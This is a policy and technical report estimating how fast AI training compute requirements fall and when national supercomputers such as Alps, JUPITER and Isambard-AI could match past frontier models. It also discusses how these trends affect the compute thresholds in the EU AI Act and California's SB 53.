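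Gundlach estimates a gain of 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026 at constant data and model size. Adding gains from better data and better use of it raises this to about 2.2-fold, but that addition relies on uncertain information about how OpenAI trained GPT-2. The contest also rewards tricks that work only on this one small model. But its results suggest a 6.8-fold gain from 2019 to 2023, more than the 2.85-fold that the MIT study of algorithmic progress, which Gundlach also led, would predict. He thinks the study probably missed some innovations.

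These experiments used little compute and included no post-training, so they don't rule out a higher rate for larger or more recent models. Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence against very high rates. On four benchmarks, they found that the best newer models scored little higher than the best older ones with the same pre-training compute. If the compute needed for a fixed capability had fallen tenfold every year, those scores should have risen a good deal. A fall that fast could have gone unnoticed on benchmarks where extra compute hardly raises scores, but probably not on all four.

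### Gains from post-training and reasoning

Post-training is the largest gap in most of these estimates because developers publish little about how much compute they spend on it. A 2023 study, whose figures Epoch AI has collected, found that individual post-training techniques usually improved performance as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30 would. Anthropic's safety policy informally estimates that all such techniques combined are equivalent to tripling training compute each year, but gives no reasoning for the estimate.

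Reasoning training is the clearest case. On tests of graduate-level science and competition mathematics, early reasoning models did about as well as ordinary models would have with ten times the training compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes this gain as being as big as the one from the transformer, at least on some benchmarks.

One gain of that size could explain much of the difference between the older and newer estimates. If pre-training kept improving threefold a year and reasoning added a factor of ten over two years, training would become about 9.5 times as efficient each year. Once every developer had adopted reasoning training, the rate would fall back towards three unless another invention brought a gain of the same size. Estimates from 2023 to 2025 may therefore be a poor guide to later years, even if they are right about their own period.

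### Why falling prices measure something else

The price of using AI has fallen faster than training compute has by most estimates. Scher calculated that the price per token at a given level of capability fell by a median of about 37-fold a year, with a weighted mean of 82-fold. But reasoning models write many more tokens to answer the same question. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measures the cost of completing a whole benchmark and finds that it fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Part of this fall comes from cheaper hardware and part from competition between sellers. To remove the effect of competition, the researchers looked only at open-weight models, which many companies can host. After also adjusting for cheaper hardware, they estimated that better algorithms contributed a gain of about threefold a year.

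That figure is very close to several estimates for training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares it with Ho and colleagues' result and Amodei's guess of fourfold a year, and all three halving times are between six and eight months. But the price figure concerns the compute needed to run a model, which can fall while training compute rises. Developers often train a small model for much longer than is efficient for training alone, because each answer then takes less compute. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting the compute for each answer tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times more training compute. A government that judged its cluster by falling prices could therefore greatly overestimate what the cluster can train.

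Tadepalli's estimate, published in October 2026, is that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls 2.5-fold a year. This is a weighted average of earlier estimates. Half the weight goes to the price study, and the rest is split equally among a study of image classifiers, the estimate by Ho and colleagues, and the part of the MIT study's gain that does not depend on scale.

### The estimates side by side

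| Source | Data | Method | Annual fall | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 231 language models, 2012–2023, pre-training only | Scaling law with a time trend | 3× | 95%: 1.5–64× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Benchmark scores up to 2025 | k from three model families, then the change in b | 6× | 1–50× across families |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Same | Regression on compute and date | 20× | 95%: 7–40× |
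| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Same | Least compute in each capability band | 10× (median) | 2–400× |
| MIRI (Scher) | Models from 2023–2025 | Least compute at each score | 16× (median), 57× (weighted mean) | 80%: 2–200×, around a judgement of 20× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons, 2019–2025 | Growth not due to compute | 3.5× | 95%: 1.9–37× |
| Mertens and colleagues | 809 models, late 2022 to early 2025 | Regression with developer effects | About 3.5× (shared methods) | None |
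| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Recipes and text from 2019–2025 | Experiments | 1.57× | None |
| Gundlach | GPT-2-sized models, 2019–2026 | Training contest | 1.6×, or 2.2× with data | None |
| Tadepalli | Earlier estimates, half the weight on running costs | Weighted average | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× |
| Epoch AI (Ho) | Published estimates up to February 2026 | Judgement | 10× | 80%: 2–50× |

In February 2026, Ho reviewed the published estimates. His best guess was that the total training compute needed for a fixed capability, including post-training, falls tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. He said this number could easily change. He believes progress is fast mainly because several different methods all give a fall of several times a year. His comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b gave a fall of 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

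Ho raises a good objection to his own figure of tenfold a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer model's methods would be about a million times as efficient, but the two models do not look different enough for that. Better data and improvements whose effect depends on scale may each explain part of the gap.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares the usual measure of algorithmic progress to economists' measure of productivity, which is the growth that known inputs can't explain. The measure of algorithmic progress therefore also includes any errors in the model of how compute works, such as ignoring scale dependence.

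Rates between about 3-fold and 16-fold a year seem the most useful for planning a national cluster. The lower figure suits a team that uses methods shared across the field, and the higher one suits a team that keeps up with the most efficient developers. A rate below 3-fold is possible, particularly for a team that cannot get good training data. Rates near 60-fold depend heavily on a few extreme results, and it's hard to believe they could last for many years.

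### A forecast that came due in September 2026

Scher used his estimate to predict that by 29 September 2026, the least compute used to reach a score of 65 on the Artificial Analysis index would be around 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. That is 20 times less than the roughly 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which was released on 29 September 2025 and scored 65.9. The predicted amount would be enough to train a model with 3 billion active parameters on about 10 trillion tokens. His 80% interval ran from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The reader who had called his method unreliable made a similar prediction of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a 13-fold fall.

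The date has passed, but nobody appears to have published a result, and current scores probably can't settle the forecast. In October 2026, the best closed model scored 58 on an Artificial Analysis index, lower than the DeepSeek model's score a year earlier. That makes sense only if the tests or the scale have changed, as Scher had expected they might. To settle the forecast, someone would have to run the late-2025 version of the index on the small models of 2026 and estimate the compute each one took. Even then, any result inside Scher's interval would be consistent with a rate anywhere from 2-fold to 200-fold, so the forecast could do little to narrow the range.

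### Is AI-assisted research raising the rate?

All these rates come from years in which people did most of the research. If AI now does a growing share of it, compute requirements may be falling faster than estimated. We can't test this properly with the estimates in the table because hardly any of the data extend into 2026. Epoch AI's list of its own work on the subject includes no new estimate of the rate after February.

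There are some indirect signs of acceleration. Epoch AI measured the share of working days on which people working on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, added code that would have taken very high effort. That share rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later, though producing more code doesn't necessarily mean finding better training methods. Gundlach reports that progress in the training contest has recently sped up, but doesn't establish why.

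An earlier apparent acceleration shows how hard such changes are to interpret. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that frontier capability rose by 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards, just short of the doubling that the researchers required to count it as an acceleration. In simulated data with no acceleration, their test still wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average. The measure also covers all progress at the frontier, so faster growth in compute could produce the same pattern.

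Tadepalli asks whether progress could keep accelerating with a constant number of chips and human researchers. In the model, two conditions must hold. AI must take over research tasks fast enough that the remaining human work doesn't hold everything back. It must also become more efficient fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. The second condition depends on a ratio:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research input

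If the ratio of efficiency growth to growth in cumulative research is above one, each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles efficiency, which supplies enough additional AI labour for the next doubling. Tadepalli's pooled estimate of efficiency growth is 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, and the growth of research staff at AI companies gives an estimate of 0.86 for cumulative research. The ratio is therefore 1.07, barely above one.

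When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion in AI progress. The result depends mainly on how fast efficiency improves. The acceleration never sustained itself in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it did in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Ho's rate of tenfold a year would raise the ratio to about 2.7, while the 1.6-fold rate from the training contest would lower it to about 0.5.

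But this model concerns the compute used to run AI researchers and deliberately leaves out limits on compute for experiments and training. Those limits could be severe. If the best new methods work only at large scale, automated researchers could invent them and still have to wait for enough chips to use them. Epoch AI's Phil Trammell also argued in July 2026 that millions of virtual researchers might struggle to divide their work and combine the results.

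*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that AI systems trying to improve themselves on a constant amount of compute might also take research in a different direction, developing methods that make ever better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories do to some extent today. Past rates are a poor guide to how fast such research would go, because the companies with the most researchers have usually been able to buy more chips instead.

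## What national clusters can train, and when

A crossing time depends on how fast requirements fall, how much compute the cluster can put into one run, and how much compute the past run used. Operators often publish their cluster's compute in a misleading form, and companies rarely publish how much compute their training runs used.

### From chip counts to a compute budget

Isambard-AI, the UK's largest public AI machine, shows the problem. It has 5,448 GH200s, which pair an ordinary processor with an H100-class AI chip, and delivers over 21 exaflops (one exaflop is 10^18 FLOP per second), according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. *Isambard-AI*, by McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, specifies that this is the speed with 8-bit numbers. That is still about twice what 5,448 H100s would deliver at the 8-bit speed listed in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users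 Documentation* (2026), 1,979 teraFLOP per second each. The difference probably comes from a feature that lets the chip skip zeros, which training rarely uses. Without it, the peak with 16-bit numbers is a little over 5 exaflops, about a quarter of the headline figure.

CSCS's *A Research Infrastructure for science with extreme-scale data and computing needs* gives a more useful specification for the Swiss machine Alps: 10,752 GH200s and 10 exaflops at 16 bits, or about 9.3 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip. So 10^15 FLOP per second is a fair round number for this generation of chips.

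Traditional supercomputer ratings are harder to convert because they measure the 64-bit arithmetic that scientific simulations need. South Korea's new machine, Han-gang, began operating in November 2026 and is rated at 614 petaflops, according to Telecompaper's *South Korea launches 614-petaflop national supercomputer*. If its chips resemble H100s, it has between 7,000 and 15,000 of them. The lower number applies if 614 petaflops is a theoretical peak, and the higher one if it is a sustained speed like the one CSCS quotes for Alps.

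The calculations below assume a utilization of 40% of peak speed, the middle of the usual range for language models, but a national cluster may well do worse. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open Swiss model with 70 billion parameters that took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP to train on Alps. Its developers estimate that a team with everything already working could repeat the run in about 90 days on 4,096 chips, which implies 21% of peak speed. The hours they logged imply about 31%, but the log leaves out failures and downtime. Smaller clusters can do better. *ALLaM* (2024) describes an Arabic and English model built by a Saudi team with up to 1,024 A100s, an older chip about a third as fast as an H100. The team got 43% to 54% of peak speed while training was running.

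### National clusters beside past frontier runs

France's Jean Zay supercomputer has a partition of 1,456 H100s, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). Germany's JUPITER has around 24,000 GH200s, according to Helmholtz's *JUPITER is Europe's fastest supercomputer*. Japan is planning a larger system with 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips (Davison, 2026, *Japan, Nvidia launch world's first national AI infrastructure*). Epoch AI counts a GB200, from the generation before Rubin, as 2.5 H100s, so the Japanese system should equal about 70,000 H100s or more.

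The table ranks these clusters alongside past training runs. Each cluster's figure is the total compute its chips could perform in 90 days at 40% utilization with 16-bit numbers. At 20% utilization, it would be half as large. The figures for past runs are Epoch AI's estimates, with Epoch's own reliability labels.

| Cluster or past run | Chips, or release date and reliability | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
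| Cluster: ALLaM's chips, Saudi Arabia (2024) | 1,024 A100s | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| Cluster: Jean Zay, France | 1,456 H100s | 4.5 × 10^24 |
| Cluster: Isambard-AI, UK | 5,448 GH200s | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Run: GPT-4 | March 2023, low precision | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Cluster: Han-gang, South Korea | 7,000–15,000 (inferred) | 2.2–4.7 × 10^25 |
| Cluster: Alps, Switzerland | 10,752 GH200s | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| Run: Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024, high precision | 3.8 × 10^25 |
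| Run: Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023, low precision | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Run: GPT-4.5 | February 2025, low precision | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| Cluster: JUPITER, Germany | About 24,000 GH200s | 7.5 × 10^25 |
| Run: Claude Opus 4 | May 2025, speculative | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Cluster: Japan's planned system | 27,500 Rubins | At least 2.2 × 10^26 |
| Run: Grok 3 | February 2025, high precision | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| Run: Grok 4 | July 2025, no label | About 5 × 10^26 |

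On paper, Alps could repeat GPT-4's training run and JUPITER could repeat GPT-4.5's, even with no improvement in methods. Isambard-AI would fall slightly short of the compute needed for GPT-4.

The estimates for closed models are rough. Epoch AI calculated GPT-4's compute from the hardware and the length of the run, but inferred some of the others from benchmark scores. When it tested the benchmark method on models whose compute it knew, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That error would move a crossing time by about nine months if requirements fall threefold a year, or about four months if they fall tenfold. The estimates don't include the newest runs, and outsiders have guessed that the largest of 2026 used around 10^27 FLOP.

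The list of clusters is incomplete too. Epoch AI's public database of GPU clusters covered an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's cluster capacity in March 2025, and Epoch AI has since retired it. Some systems are also hard to rank. *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications* (Wang and Ma, 2026) describes the Sugon 8000, which can support over 100,000 Chinese-made chips and will connect to the national computing network. If each chip had a quarter of an H100's speed, a full system would be slightly faster than JUPITER, but the stated capacity doesn't show how many chips have been installed.

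All of these machines are small compared with those of the leading companies. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, December 2025) estimated that the largest data centre could complete over 20 such runs a month. JUPITER could complete roughly one a month. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the speed of the leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months and that private systems had outpaced those of governments and universities.

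### A crossing time worked through

Take a cluster of 5,000 chips, slightly smaller than Isambard-AI. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so

cluster budget = 5,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is that of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 32 times the cluster's budget. By the crossing-time formula, the cluster can start an equivalent run after

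t = ln 32 / ln g

years, which is 3.2 years for g = 3. A run of 10^26 FLOP is only 6.4 times the budget, so it comes within reach sooner.

| Yearly fall in the requirement | Years until a run of 5 × 10^26 is within reach | Years until a run of 10^26 is within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 13 | 7.1 |
| 2.2× | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| 3× | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| 10× | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 20× | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The rates come from earlier sections. 1.3 is Byrnes's estimate for the core learning algorithm alone, 2.2 is the MIT extrapolation, and 10 is Epoch AI's best guess for all of training.

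The wait begins when the original model is released. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, so a government with this cluster could begin an equivalent training run in September 2028 if compute requirements fall threefold a year, or in January 2027 if they fall tenfold. At 20-fold a year, it could have started in September 2026. At 1.3-fold, it would have to wait until 2038, and few chips last that long.

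When a cluster can train a given model depends less on its size than on how fast compute requirements fall. If requirements fall threefold a year, JUPITER, which has almost five times as many chips as the example cluster, could train the model 1.4 years earlier. Jean Zay's partition, which has less than a third as many chips as the example cluster, could train it 1.1 years later. If requirements fall tenfold a year, only about 14 months separate JUPITER and Jean Zay's partition.

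Grok 4 may also be a poor starting point, because the formula requires the least compute that could produce the capability, not the amount one company used. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that evaluators didn't find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' better methods. If 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's speculative figure for Opus 4, was enough for roughly the same ability, the example cluster's wait shrinks to about two years at the threefold rate and one year at the tenfold rate. The one-year wait has already ended if counted from Opus 4's release in May 2025.

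### Longer runs and lower precision

A government could train for a year instead of 90 days, which would give it four times the compute. If the compute requirement falls threefold a year, the longer run can start about 15 months earlier. It takes nine months longer, so the model is finished only about six months sooner. If the requirement falls tenfold a year, the longer run can start only about seven months earlier, so the model is finished about two months later than it would be with a 90-day run.

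There is therefore a best length. Suppose a government wants the most capable model it can have by a certain date, and its team cannot change methods once training has begun. A run of L years has to use the methods available L years before the date, so its effective compute is proportional to

L × g^(−L)

which is highest when L = 1 / ln g. For g = 3 that is about 11 months, for g = 10 about five, and for g = 20 about four. Epoch AI has estimated the longest sensible run for AI companies from similar considerations, but it also counts better hardware and growing budgets, which give companies further reasons to wait. The owner of a finished cluster has only better methods to wait for, so somewhat longer runs can make sense there.

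Using 8-bit numbers would double the peak speed and bring the crossing forward by seven or eight months if compute requirements fall threefold a year, or by under four months if they fall tenfold. A real run would gain less, because teams usually keep the more delicate calculations at higher precision. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a peak speed only about 1.5 times higher for 8-bit training when converting training compute into costs for two Chinese companies. Only one model in its sample used 8-bit training.

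### Reinforcement learning takes more chip time per operation

The example assumes that the chips spend all 90 days on ordinary pre-training. Models since late 2024 have also been trained with reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage behind reasoning models. In this stage the model writes out its attempts at problems one token at a time, which uses the chips much less fully than pre-training does. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilization for pre-training on the slightly weaker chips available in China, and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, though their appendix uses 1% to 10% for the latter.

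If a fifth of the example run's operations go to reinforcement learning at 10% utilization, pre-training takes 72 days and reinforcement learning another 72, so the run takes 144 days instead of 90. To finish in 90 days, the run must shrink to about 10^25 FLOP in total, or to about 6 × 10^24 if half the operations go to reinforcement learning.

But these operations can improve a model much more. According to Epoch AI's comparison with GPT-4o, the compute that OpenAI used for o1's reasoning training would have made almost no difference if it had gone to extra pre-training. So a government that divides its 90 days this way gets a smaller FLOP total and quite possibly a better model. Reasoning training also makes the table a worse guide, because two runs of equal size can now produce models with very different abilities.

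Reinforcement learning is also harder to engineer. A team has to run and evaluate several instances of a model in parallel, which strains memory and the links between chips (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026, *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*).

### The final run is the smaller part of the work

Before the final training run, developers test ideas at small scale, generate data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu compared spending on these activities with spending on final runs.

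| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Everything else, as a multiple of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 9.4× |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 7.1× |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 3.4× |

These are shares of spending. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the FLOP, because they keep chips less busy than a final run does. But spending is the better measure for a fixed-size cluster, because it depends mostly on how many hours the companies use the chips, busy or not, and a finished cluster has a limited supply of chip-hours.

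Suppose the government gives its team the 5,000 chips for one year, which must cover both experiments and the final training run. If the team divides its compute between the two in the same ratio as MiniMax, it has 82 days for the final run, close to the 90 in the example. At OpenAI's ratio, it has only 35 days, and the budget for the final run drops to 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Grok 4's run is then 83 times larger than that budget, instead of 32 times. The wait to match Grok 4 grows from 3.2 years to 4.0 if compute requirements fall threefold a year, or from 1.5 to 1.9 if they fall tenfold.

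A team that copies known methods should need fewer experiments than one that invents them. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs fits this idea, but Z.ai, which is also behind the frontier, spends about the same share as OpenAI. Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle the matter. MiniMax's figure also depends on a rough estimate for one family of video models, and without that family its share falls to about 12%.

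*Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes the Swiss programme's successor to the first Apertus model, reports about 2 million chip-hours in logged production runs, out of 9 million allocated to the project. That is 22%, almost the same as MiniMax's share, although the remaining hours did not necessarily all go to experiments. Some of the waste was avoidable. The team threw away its first run of the smaller model because it had doubled the learning rate based on small tests that turned out not to apply. The run had also silently left out much of the best English text, mathematics and code, because people had stored the data in personal directories, nobody had a complete list, and the launch scripts found only part of it.

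### Training a model and running it in many copies

A cluster that can train a model as capable as an earlier frontier model can also run it, but its owner may not be able to run it at anything near the scale of the company that reached that level first.

DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, so each token takes about 7.4 × 10^10 operations. At 5% utilization, a plausible level for generating text, the 5,000 chips could produce about 3.4 million tokens per second. If each copy generates 50 tokens per second, the chips could run about 68,000 copies at once. They could run only about 6,200 copies of a model like Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all 405 billion parameters for every token.

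"Copy" here means a stream of work, not a separate set of parameters in memory. One loaded model can answer many requests at once, so these numbers are much higher than the cluster's chip count divided by the number of chips each model occupies. Memory still limits how a cluster can run a large model. A GH200 on Alps has 96 gigabytes of fast memory, so an open model of one terabyte needs eleven chips just to hold it. Those chips also have to exchange data quickly to work as one. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 index that compares chips for this purpose by memory and communication as well as FLOP per second. An ageing cluster may do worse on such an index than its chip count suggests.

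Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. That is about 350 times the example cluster and 70 times JUPITER. OpenAI needs much of this for research and for its customers, and Nesov, a commentator on the forum LessWrong, argued in 2025 that it lacked enough of the newest linked racks to widely offer a model larger than GPT-5. He argued that OpenAI would have to restrict access to such a model by price or usage limits. If a company with that many chips had this trouble, a government with 5,000 should expect it too.

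How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. Ten thousand copies are plenty for searching an enemy's software for flaws, and a single copy might be enough to help design a pathogen. For automated AI research, tens of thousands of copies would be a large staff by human standards, but each would also need chips for its experiments, and the leading companies could run hundreds of times as many copies. While the national team is training its next model, the chips used for training also can't run the current one.

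### Would a government give one team the whole machine?

The table assumes that the whole cluster would be used for training, which rarely happens. The Apertus team used up to 4,096 of Alps's 10,752 chips, or 38%, while CSCS continued to serve weather forecasters and other scientists. This partial use and the low utilization explain why the run took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifth of the 3.3 × 10^25 in the table. If compute requirements fell threefold a year, a country that could use only as much compute as the Apertus run would wait 3.9 years for Grok 4's capability, compared with 2.5 years if it could use the whole of Alps at 40% utilization.

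Projects on other machines get even smaller shares of the time. Lucie, a French model with 7 billion parameters, used about 575,000 chip-hours over three months, which was 18% of the Jean Zay partition's capacity for that period and about 5% of its yearly supply. *Samples, Sources, Space* (2026), a study of brain images, trained its models on 64 to 256 of JUPITER's chips, at most around 1% of the machine. The University of Bristol allocates time on Isambard-AI through competitive calls, except for dedicated access for companies in a government fund. Singapore's new Aspire 2B is open to some 9,000 researchers, according to *Singapore launches new AI supercomputer to boost climate, healthcare research* (Koh, 2026).

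A determined government could change these rules quickly. CSCS moves chips from one group of users to another by changing labels in its management software, and it temporarily enlarged the Apertus team's share to meet a release deadline. The same flexibility can also cut a long run short. Training of the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus 1.5 stopped before it had used all its image and audio data, because the next Apertus training campaign needed the chips. The researchers think this is one reason the model did little better than the much smaller version on images and audio.

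Staffing may be a larger obstacle. Coles and colleagues describe months of work by the Swiss centre, Nvidia and the manufacturer HPE to make the Alps supercomputer train one model reliably. An operating system bug kept crashing machines. The system's maintainers had fixed it in 2022, but the newest version approved for Alps still contained it. Slow shared storage made training speed vary between runs, and a faulty compiler made large jobs almost certain to fail at the start. After the repairs, the team got about 80% of ideal scaling on 4,096 chips, but nobody has shown that Alps would do the same on all 10,752.

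A team only has to solve these problems once, and the Swiss have published many of their solutions. But a 90-day run on all of Alps would use about five times as much compute as the Apertus run, and one on all of JUPITER about 11 times as much. Runs of that size would probably bring new problems, and experienced people are scarce. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) points out that the United States and China have a large share of the world's top AI researchers as well as of its computing power. In any other country, a fixed-size cluster may have enough compute to match a former frontier model well before its team could complete the training run.

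## What fixed thresholds miss and what they sweep in

A national team could match a former frontier model without crossing a legal threshold. The main laws on advanced AI cover models largely on the basis of training compute, with thresholds of 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 in California. These thresholds stay fixed while methods improve and budgets grow.

### Two drifts in opposite directions

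Better methods carry capable models below a fixed threshold. The crossing-time formula gives the wait, with the threshold in place of the cluster budget:

t = ln(C0 / threshold) / ln g

Outsiders have guessed that the largest training run of 2026 uses roughly 10^27 FLOP. If compute requirements fall threefold a year, a developer could train an equally capable model with less than 10^26 FLOP after 2.1 years and less than 10^25 after 4.2 years. If they fall tenfold a year, those times shorten to one and two years. After that, a developer could match today's best model without reaching the corresponding threshold.

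Growing budgets have the opposite effect, pushing more models over a fixed threshold. When negotiators agreed on the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, it was about a fifth of the compute used to train Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of that year. It is a hundredth of a 10^27 FLOP run. A company can now cross the threshold with a model that isn't among the best.

Both drifts affect the same models. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2026. At the threefold yearly rate, training would be 27 times as efficient as it was three years earlier, so the model's effective compute would be 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP by 2023 standards, more than five times what Gemini Ultra used. The model would be far behind the leading models of 2026 but better than any that existed when lawmakers chose the threshold.

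Whether a threshold covers too many models depends on the law's purpose. If the purpose is to monitor the frontier, a threshold that covers dozens of models behind it wastes regulators' time. If the purpose is to cover every model above some level of danger, a model should stay covered after others overtake it, because it is no less dangerous than before. Even then, the original threshold might have been too low. Models of GPT-4's class have been on sale for years without causing a catastrophe, which suggests that much of the paperwork for models just above 10^25 FLOP does little to improve safety.

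### How many models will cross

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will have passed each threshold by the end of 2028. The median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 FLOP (90% interval 45 to 148).

They started with the total compute used for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of the 6.3-fold past growth in their data and the 3.4-fold growth in a detailed forecast, which they gave three times the weight. They assumed that 40% of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes as developers did from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest one.

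A simplified version of their model shows why the count accelerates. If models ten times as large receive ten times as much compute in total, each tenfold range of sizes contains about the same number of models. The number released in a year above a threshold T is then roughly

models per year = ln(M / T) / s

where M is the compute of the year's largest run and s is that run's share of all the compute used to train released models. With s at 15%, about 15 models a year fall within a factor of ten of the largest, since ln 10 is 2.3. If M grows fourfold a year, the number above a fixed T rises by about nine each year, because ln 4 is 1.4. The yearly count keeps rising, and the running total rises faster still.

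The number of new models above the threshold each year stays level if the threshold moves with M. Kumar and Manning forecast a median of 14 to 16 such models a year through 2028 if the threshold stays at a tenth of the largest run's compute.

Their numbers could be too high or too low. The database they used lists only notable models, so it misses many smaller ones, but it also includes some models the laws don't cover. The EU's rules apply to general-purpose models, so they may exclude video generators, and they don't apply to a model that a Chinese company trains and offers only in China. Companies that modify someone else's model might add to the total.

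The forecast is hard to check because most companies keep their training compute secret. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning used outside estimates to count about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. Nobody appears to have published a comparable count since. A year later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass the EU's threshold in the coming months, which is consistent with the forecast but is only a weak test of it.

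The forecast also assumes that developers will keep using their growing supply of compute for larger training runs, but at least one leading company has done so less than outsiders thought.

### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some took considerably less, and the models below 10^26 include some that advanced the frontier. McCandlish thinks that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses and that better algorithms produced much of the recent progress, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

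*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong discussion, reports McCandlish's later clarification that the figure includes post-training. In the same discussion, Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for exceptions. He thinks the Mythos and Fable models may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too, while Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably used less.

A frontier model can therefore fall below California's threshold at release, even without years of efficiency gains. A frontier-connected threshold might have missed the same models, because a threshold at a tenth of the largest run of 2026 would also have been 10^26 FLOP if that run did use 10^27. Both kinds of threshold depend on the most capable models being among the largest, which was only partly true in 2026.

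The disclosure also implies that JUPITER already has enough hardware, on paper, to train some of the frontier models of 2026 in about four months, if its users had Anthropic's methods and data. Even the example cluster of 5,000 chips would need less than two years of progress at the threefold rate to do the same.

backslashN calls this really bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Astral Codex Ten's Plan A lets researchers publish their algorithms because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them, and backslashN fears that unwatched clusters may already be large enough. That seems premature for a run of 10^26 FLOP. It takes about 32,000 H100s to finish one in 90 days, and Scher and colleagues think inspectors could probably find a data centre a third of that size. A run of 10^25 takes only about 3,200, which is closer to the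 sizes at which they become unsure. Much depends on how far below 10^26 the smallest of these Claude models were, and McCandlish gave no figure for that.

### What crossing the EU's threshold triggers

EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

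The count includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data as well as the main training run, but this adds little to the total for a distilled model, because the teacher's examples take so little compute to produce.

The AI Act partly addresses both problems. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or reach are comparable to those of models above it, and a panel of scientists can alert the Commission to such models. Both remedies apply to one model at a time, and the Commission can designate only models it knows about.

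The Commission may also raise or lower the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Bertuzzi reported that, as of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged an update. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since July, appears to have left the threshold unchanged. It mainly postpones duties for high-risk systems, bans AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent and reduces paperwork for smaller companies.

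### What crossing the American thresholds triggers

Under SB 53, a California law, anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning, is a frontier developer and must publish a transparency report before releasing the model. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, according to the National Law Review. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

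The law can therefore cover a company but not some of its best models. If Anthropic trained even one model with more than 10^26 FLOP, it is a frontier developer, but it does not have to publish a transparency report for a Claude model trained with less.

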